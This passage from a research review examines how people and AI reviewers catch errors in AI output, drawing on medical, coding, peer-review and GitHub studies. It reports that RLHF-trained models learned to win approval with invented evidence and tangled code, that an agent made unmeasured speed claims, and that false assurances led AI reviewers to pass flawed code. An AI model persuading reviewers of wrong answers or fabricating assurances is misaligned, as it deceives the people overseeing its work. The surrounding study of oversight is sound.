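Experts can still make mistakes by following incorrect AI output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Just over half of the participants had more than 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task while able to see a working AI system's estimates. About half of the system's estimates were very accurate, and the others contained substantial errors.

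Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), someone who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side, while in 29, someone who had been wrong followed it to the right side. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the average error in the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

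Both results can be true. Suppose that 27% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist working alone says 40%, and the AI says 10%. If she settles on 24%, her error shrinks from 13 points to 3, but her estimate is now below the threshold, so she may withhold a test that would have worked. The AI therefore helped only if the patient's treatment depends on the percentage itself rather than on whether it is above the threshold.

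The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a false acceptance rate. No group repeated the task without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the 38 changes for the worse.

The pathologists had a ten-second limit on half of the images. There were 19 harmful changes with the limit and 19 without it. In those cases, the estimates were off by 28 points with the limit and 19 without it, but this difference could be chance because there were so few cases and the spread was so wide.

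There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, the pathologists' average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

The pathologists' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the same scale with each step up through four bands of experience. They were more confident in their estimates when they had the AI's help, and they relied on it most in the cases where they were most confident.

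Other medical studies have found similar effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of earlier clinical software, in which doctors dropped a correct answer in favor of the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical decision by 26%. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

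### Wrong answers that sound right

A reviewer's success also depends on how convincing the errors are. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people sometimes approve of answers that are merely persuasive, RLHF could teach the model to persuade.

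In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models that are now long out of date. In the first task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Participants judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

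The training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. To measure how often people approved wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
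|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a scorer trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a scorer trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance, although they put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

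After training, the model's false arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. One program failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the student wrote.

These results bear on whether training removes obvious faults or makes them subtle, a question Bowkis and colleagues left open. Wen and colleagues compared wrong outputs on the same questions, so false acceptance must have risen because the model's wrong answers had become harder to detect, not merely because it had stopped failing on easy questions.

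But ordinary RLHF may not be the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages very short. In about 87% of cases, this left the model too little text to work out the answer. The scoring model saw no passage at all, so it could not reward arguments for being true, and the model being trained could learn little except persuasion.

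Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they used the newer model with the short passages, it learned little but no longer became less accurate as its scores rose, so the choice of model mattered as well as the missing text. Wen told them that the restriction on the text was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole passage either, but the published paper does not mention it.

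Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. The programming experiment had a similar but smaller problem, because training truncated about a third of the task descriptions. Training also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

Whatever made the trained model so persuasive, people did accept 65% to 70% of its wrong answers. But they had only three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so nobody could have read one in full. A reviewer who has not read the source can judge only how the argument sounds.

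The most practical lesson from the programming result is that a check loses much of its value when the model that produced the work was trained against a very similar check. In a trial run, students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. The students then checked the programs in much the same way as the training had, and accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

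*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made a model use more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths in a test about a marketplace, although more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating after training. These results don't measure how many people were misled.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing without any special training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's answers made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. In another experiment, people choosing a car enjoyed searching with a language model more than with an ordinary search engine, even when they made less accurate decisions.

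### When a person and an AI do better together

Suppose that a share *q* of an AI's outputs is right. A reviewer turns a share *c* of the wrong ones into right ones and, by mistake, a share *r* of the right ones into wrong ones. The review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *q*)*c* > *qr*

If 90 outputs in 100 are right and a reviewer corrects six of the ten wrong ones, she can spoil five right ones and still improve the total to 91. If she spoils ten, only 86 are right, fewer than the AI got right alone. If 99 outputs in 100 are right and she still corrects 60% of the errors, she makes the total worse once she spoils more than about 0.6% of the right ones. As AI systems improve, knowing when to leave an output alone becomes a larger part of a reviewer's skill. Both groups in the West Point study were worse at this than at resisting bad advice.

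Medical trials fit this pattern. Bokov and colleagues summarise three randomised trials, in which AI generally helped doctors but the combination did not reliably beat the AI:

- In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases no better, to a statistically significant degree, than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases.
- In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about how to manage patients but made them take longer. The combination did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.
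- In 2026, Everett and colleagues had doctors consult an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone.

In the 2026 meta-analyses that Bokov and colleagues cite, doctors assisted by language models did better on average than unassisted doctors on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely between models, cases and study designs, and the average may be too high because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published.

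People without medical training fared worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The participants did no better than people using their usual resources, and worse than the models did alone, so some of the models' knowledge evidently didn't reach them through the conversation.

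A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. To decide whether a doctor must approve the AI's output, the hospital needs to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone, and the evidence for human review is weaker in that comparison. That evidence also covers average accuracy on written cases. A doctor who doesn't improve the average may still prevent a rare and dangerous mistake, but trials of this size would probably not detect that.

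### What checking costs in time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how AI affects working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

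The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A developer's impression that checking AI output takes little time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

The programmers spent part of their time checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and solved it by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and just over half said they often had to make major changes to it.

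Still, screen recordings show that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of their time. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, less than the 19 minutes lost. Writing prompts, waiting for answers and sitting idle also took time. However, the 9% probably understates the time spent checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that work must have gone into checking whether the AI's code ran properly.

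The programmers knew their code unusually well, and the projects were large, old and strict about quality. These conditions make AI less useful and its mistakes more annoying. The programmers also used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. Both ranges include no effect.

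AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long either task took.

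For these reasons, METR regards the new figures as very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. But it thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown is probably out of date. Neither trial separately measures the effort of checking a modern agent's work.

### Whether using AI weakens the skills reviewers need

Catalini and colleagues worry that people will not learn to judge work if agents do the routine tasks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic tested a short-term version of this idea. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two small tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and understanding how the library works.

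Participants who had used AI scored an average of 50%, against 67% for those who had worked by hand, and the gap was largest on the questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which was not statistically significant. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored much better than those who handed over the whole task. But participants chose their own approach, so the difference in scores may partly be because more curious or more able programmers chose different approaches.

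The experiment measured what people knew about one library shortly after they first used it, so it cannot show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. Its most direct implication is that junior programmers who are asked to approve an agent's code may not know enough to spot its errors if it uses a library they have never used by hand.

### From the laboratory to daily review

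Experimenters plant far more errors than most reviewers encounter, because collecting enough data at realistic error rates would take too long. If 2% of the changes sent to a reviewer are faulty and she reads 50 a week, she sees one faulty change a week on average. Researchers would need about 80 faulty changes to estimate a false acceptance rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points, and she would take more than a year and a half to review that many. Beck and colleagues showed each participant four errors in about ten minutes by making more than half of the values wrong.

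None of these experiments tested errors that rare. The lowest rate Anthis and colleagues used was one failure in ten, and people who saw that rate were the most willing to rely on the tool. Beck's participants, by contrast, had good reason to stay suspicious. If reviewers relax when errors are rare, people miss errors more often in everyday work than they did in the laboratory, but these experiments cannot show how much more often.

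Participants in many of these studies also know that their job is to judge whether something is right. In ordinary work, people are trying to finish a task and may never ask whether the output is right. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 experiments in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism. So when someone relies on a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they suspected nothing, suspected something but did not check, or checked and missed the error, though a team would need to respond differently to each.

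Planted errors are also nearly always visible on the page, as a wrong number, a wrong diagnosis or a program that gives the wrong result. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its design tests only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss something the machine didn't mention. Some of the most damaging faults are omissions, like the missing check for returned goods in the shop owner's refund rule.

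Other features of the laboratory make people seem worse at catching errors than they are. Wen's judges had three minutes and could not ask anyone for help. A pull request reviewer can usually take until the next day, run the program, question the person who requested the change, or refuse to decide. The reviewer may also know the code well, as METR's programmers did, and a second reviewer or an automated test may catch errors the first one misses.

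Because these influences have opposite effects, a false acceptance rate from one experiment is a poor estimate for any particular team. Comparisons within an experiment should carry over better, because both sides were tested under the same artificial conditions. For example, reviewers at work are unlikely to find misapplied rules easier to spot than mistyped digits. But a session of an hour or less cannot show whether someone who reads carefully on her first day still does so after several hundred error-free changes.

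## Experiments on aids to checking, including AI reviewers

If people miss many errors when they check AI output unaided, a team can change how they check or give part of the checking to another machine. Researchers have tested both approaches, and most of the gains they found were modest. Someone also has to check the machine checkers' output.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they can rely on a machine. The best-known step is having people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance. This fits the West Point study, where participants answered before seeing the advice and seldom switched to a wrong answer.

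Reducing over-reliance on AI does not guarantee better decisions. In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors benefited from the AI even when they consulted it before forming an opinion.

Deciding first also takes time that the AI was supposed to save. A pathologist can estimate the share of tumour cells in an image in ten seconds, but a programmer who had to write her own version of every pull request before opening the agent's would have no use for the agent. She can still decide part of the answer beforehand, such as what the program should output for a few awkward inputs or which files the change should touch. The programmer in the refund example did this when she wrote down the expected results of the payment tests in advance.

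### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, as in the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. But Liu and Gao cite research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

Suppose an AI reports that a company emitted 41,200 tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023. Adding that the figure comes from the company's audited data reassures the reader but gives them nothing to check, whereas adding "page 37, third row, 2023 column" lets them look it up in a few seconds. The page reference would probably have helped Beck's participants with mistyped digits and wrong years. It would have helped little with values that broke the task's rules, because a reader can find a number where the AI said it was and still not realise that the rules exclude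 it. For those errors, the explanation would also have to show which rule applies and why.

In code review, the easiest explanation to check is an input that makes the program fail. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 232 reviews in which an AI rejected a change. In 216 of them, the AI gave an input and its output, or a command it had run and the result. A person can often confirm such a report in a minute, even if finding the fault by reading the code would have taken an hour.

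Developers also seem to prefer comments they can act on. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed about 53,000 AI-written review comments in open-source Python projects. Including a suggested code change was the strongest predictor that a developer would resolve a comment, while developers were less likely to resolve long and complex comments. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had made the choice on purpose.

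This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because comments with a ready-made fix may concern easier problems. Cynthia and colleagues also counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved, which people can do without confirming that the AI was right. A ready-made fix makes a comment easier to accept as well as to check. Beck's participants objected less when objecting took more work, and a one-click fix could make developers more likely to agree in the same way.

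### Discussion, and AI as a judge of research plans

A research proposal can't be checked by running it or looking it up in a source table. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. They first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with one another, which also let them test whether discussion helps people judge proposals.

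Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience reviewed them, with four reading each set. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence.

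Across all levels of confidence, agreement with the other pair fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. It rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons. Still, the transcripts show a plausible way for discussion to help. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct. A reviewer's confidence may also be a better guide after she has heard someone disagree.

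For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these rankings. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both.

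The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices. Nearly all the others performed at about chance level. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

Two biases explain some of the models' errors. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured the proposal that better answered the research question, although the instructions for both people and models were not to focus on that. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 choices between proposals written for different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it matched only about a quarter of the 18 choices between proposals for the same question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question,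 the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. So part of the gap comes from failing to follow the scoring rules, which developers can probably fix more easily than poor judgement about research.

The labels also record only the researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that people can form a considered opinion under such conditions. The results are good evidence that these models could not replace these researchers, but they don't show whether the researchers or the models would choose more valuable research.

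### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Judges can agree more easily about a single criticism than about a whole proposal, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviewers by their individual criticisms. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original human reviews were public. Three AI agents reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review, with access to the supplementary files and any code.

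Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms that people and AI had written about papers in the scientists' own subfields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
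|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms mattered. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a statistically significant margin, and the other two were level with that reviewer. Newer models have since replaced all three.

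The AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper, whereas people could make as many as they liked. This limit probably raised the AI reviewers' percentages, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI. The best human reviewers made about twice as many fully useful criticisms in total as GPT-5.2 did. The AI's lead also depends heavily on ratings of significance. When two scientists graded the same criticism on that three-point scale, they agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

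About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, and an editor using its reviews would have to recognise and discard these. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. A specialist could dismiss many of these mistakes quickly, but an editor from another field might not.

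The study does not give a false acceptance rate for AI reviewers. The scientists graded only the criticisms that someone had made, so no reviewer was marked down for a fault that all of them missed. The journals went on to publish all 82 papers, so the study also provides little evidence about whether an AI reviewer would stop a paper that deserved rejection.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, compared with 26% for a second human reviewer, so replacing one person with an AI only slightly reduces the variety of a panel's criticisms.

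Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would have greater drawbacks. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human reviewers' points, but made the same criticism for only 46%. AI reviewers also repeated one another: 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% for two people, so a second AI opinion is less independent than a second human one. Kim and colleagues used another model to judge which criticisms matched, after testing it against pairs labelled by hand.

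### AI reviewers that see the defect and pass the code

An AI code reviewer usually has to give a verdict as well as comments. Shen and colleagues tested such verdicts on 90 agent-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests that a standard benchmark uses to decide whether a patch solves the reported issue. By a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests, 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

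Three models from Anthropic reviewed every patch at three levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests but had no internet access.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55, at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37, 26, 25 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 9 and 12 cents |
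| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36, 33, 27 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3 and 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43, 35, 28 | 2, 7, 4 | under 1 cent |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the incorrect patches. In the larger collection of Django patches that this sample came from, about 17 in every 100 that passed the benchmark's tests were wrong. Opus at high effort would reject roughly nine of those 17, along with five of the 83 correct ones. This would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, making Opus a useful filter for 12 cents but not a substitute for other checks.

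Asking the same model again would add little. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. Asking a different model helps somewhat, though Opus and Haiku missed many of the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and adding Haiku at high effort would have raised the total to 34.

The AI reviewers often noticed the defect in a wrong patch, even when they accepted it. Models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews, and in 111 of those their comments described the behaviour that made the patch wrong. Haiku at high effort described the defect in about 33 of its 55 reviews of wrong patches but rejected the patch on that ground in only 17, so anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed the other 16 or so warnings.

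A team could therefore send a patch to a person whenever the AI's review accepts it but includes a specific functional concern. This would have caught 163 of the 290 mistaken acceptances, if the person had judged those patches correctly. Shen and colleagues did not count how often the AI reviews of correct patches included similar concerns, so we can't tell how much of the human reviewers' time the rule would take.

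The models may also have been right to accept some of these patches. For 32 of the 55, the written issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The issue clearly requires that behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. It accepted eight (35%) of the 23 patches outside the doubtful group. With so few patches left, the advantage of high effort over low is no longer statistically clear. A single language model sorted the patches into these groups, and models also decided whether each review had described the defect, so both sets of figures need to be checked by hand.

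### When one machine vouches for another

AI reviewers rarely work from the code alone. They may also receive a summary from the agent that made the change, or the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. Liu and Gao tested what happens when this evidence is false.

One experiment used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair consisting of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Models from four vendors audited the functions with different notes attached. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that a check the repair had added was missing.

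The false assurances did far more damage than the false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they cut detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In a follow-up with seven further models, false assurances again swayed verdicts more than false alarms did.

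Instructing the model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. It worked better to have one call to the model check each note against the code, then include the list of failed notes in the auditing call. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

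Checklists may carry a similar risk. In a preliminary trial on 30 pairs, one model judged 11 pairs correctly when given the analyser's facts as plain notes, but only five or six when given them as a list of items to work through. After dealing with every item, it was more likely to call the function safe. The trial was very small, but the same thing could happen to a person filling in a long form.

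Liu and Gao tested models, not people, but human reviewers also see many assurances in pull requests, such as the .NET agent's claims about speed, which it had not measured. A reviewer who is short of time would probably do well to check claims that something is safe or finished before claims that something is wrong, because a false alarm tends to become apparent once someone investigates it.

### What tests and proofs take over

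Tests and formal proofs don't depend on anyone's attention, so they can replace some reading. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Formal verification proves that the program meets a precise specification for every input that the specification covers. Both are forms of verification, so people still have to validate the expected results or the specification.

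The tests run on Shen's patches made both kinds of error, passing incorrect patches and failing correct ones. People had screened the benchmark's original tests for fairness, yet stronger tests rejected 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that had passed them, or nearly 19%. The stronger tests were sometimes too strict. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the 60 patches they had first labelled as wrong, they found seven that failed only because a test required a detail of the official fix that was not in the issue, such as the name of an internal function or the wording of a message. They also found three supposedly correct patches that failed on inputs that no test covered.

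A proof would cover the untried inputs, but it would show only that the program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. Suppose an agent is asked to write a program to sort a list of names, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the names in the input. A person who reads only the first version may well approve it, because a correct sorting program would meet it too.

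Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, give a more practical example, in which an online shop's software records each order as pending, paid, shipped or cancelled. A coding agent adds the "cancelled" status to the page that customers see but not to the function that processes orders, so a customer can see an order marked as cancelled when it hasn't been. They propose a check that stops the program from compiling until that function handles every possible status.

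With this check, nobody has to search the code for forgotten cases. Someone still has to consider what the program does in each case, because code that sends a payment reminder for a cancelled order would also compile.

Mitchell and Shaaban want a system that runs beside the coding agent, turns the developer's wishes into precise checks and asks the developer to approve a plain-language version of each. Their prototype catches the cancelled-order fault, but they report no measurement of how much it helps. Plain language lets people who cannot read formal specifications approve the checks. But it also adds another machine-made translation, so a developer may approve an English sentence that does not quite match the formal check.

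If the specification is short and seldom changes, people can approve it in much less time than it would take to read the code. Boehm expected projects to end up working this way if their requirements were stable and their errors dangerous. In vibe coding, the requirements build up from one request to the next, and a new one can contradict an old one without anyone noticing. A prover can often detect the contradiction once both requirements are stated formally, but a person has to decide which one to keep.

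Some of what matters also lies outside the program. No proof about the shop's refund software could have revealed the empty boxes.

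## What software repositories show about human review of AI-written code

The experiments on error detection lasted an hour or two at most, and the experimenters had usually planted the errors. Public code repositories record the same kind of work by thousands of reviewers under ordinary conditions over many months. GitHub keeps every pull request with its comments, approvals and dates. But nobody knows which of these pull requests were faulty, so researchers cannot calculate a false acceptance rate from them. They can only measure how often people leave a record of reviewing, such as a comment or an approval, and how those records change.

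### Identifying agents' work and people's reviews

A researcher first has to pick out the pull requests that agents wrote. Some agents, such as Copilot and Devin, open them from their own accounts. Others work through a person's account and leave a signature in the text, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Another clue is a branch (the working copy of the code that holds the change) whose name begins with "codex/" or "cursor/".

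Which pull requests researchers study depends on what they accept as evidence that an AI agent was involved. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, started with 4.6 million candidates and excluded 38% of them, nearly always because the only evidence was the branch name, which they considered unreliable because users can choose any name. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, checked samples of pull requests with only this evidence in AI research repositories. They found further evidence of an agent for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones, and could not determine whether an agent was involved in the rest. Excluding pull requests identified only by branch name therefore probably removes a lot of genuine work by OpenAI's Codex, which often leaves no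 other mark.

Every rule also misses AI-written code that programmers submit as their own, which the studies generally count as human work. By mid-2026, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of the pull requests they studied, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Studies of "agent" and "human" pull requests therefore compare obvious agent work with a mixture of human work and undetected AI work.

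Human reviews are also hard to identify. Bots post test results and style warnings in the same threads as people, and sometimes do so from ordinary user accounts. A person may comment to criticise the code, thank someone or give the agent an instruction, or may approve the code without commenting.

### How often a person reviews an agent's pull request

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by AI agents. All came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The study found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by agents, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. Only 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person.

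The picture changes in the repositories where the dataset includes both agents' and people's pull requests:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one comment by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people alone (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed by agents alone (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
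| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34% | 22% |

In these projects, people took part in reviews equally often whether a human or an agent had written the code, but AI reviewers joined more often when the author was an agent. Some of that difference may come from how reviews were counted, because a coding agent often replies to its reviewer, and one reply would turn a human-only review into a mixed one. In the remaining repositories, 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review, so the 61% figure depends heavily on which projects are in the sample.

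About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing style check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. Most of the remaining comments fell into a category that Duma and colleagues call human review, which also includes remarks such as "looks good to me". The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but gave up because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

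They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their figures would miss a review by a maintainer who studied a change for an hour and approved it without comment. They warn readers not to treat the results as proof that oversight has weakened.

Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 repositories up to February 2026, counting only merged pull requests, and found that human review of agent-written code became much more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests were merged without any human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight.

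The median project reviewed nearly all of its merged agent work in every month, so the typical project contributed little to this improvement. Most of the change must have come from a minority of projects that had been merging agent work without review, either because they began reviewing it or because they later made up a smaller share of the total. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

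Projects that skipped reviews seemed to do so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of bug fixes. Basing review on risk fits Boehm's spiral model, but skipping it for tests is questionable, since some of the .NET agent's tests treated an existing bug as correct.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked whether the review was independent, and here the answer depends on a definition. Averaged across projects, the pull requests divide as follows:

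| Who examined the change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| At least one other person | 25.4% | 48.0% |

Human work gets an independent review 48% of the time. The figure for agent work is 25% if the agent is treated as a tool and the developer who started it as the author, but 66% if the agent is treated as the author, because that developer then counts as an independent reviewer.

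GitHub takes the first view when it stops the person who requested a Copilot pull request from supplying a required approval. That is the safer rule, since a colleague is more likely to question a bad request. But the developer who made the request can also catch the problem. Toub gave the agent the regular-expression task and was the one who saw that it was a mistake.

### Whether reviewers grow more lenient

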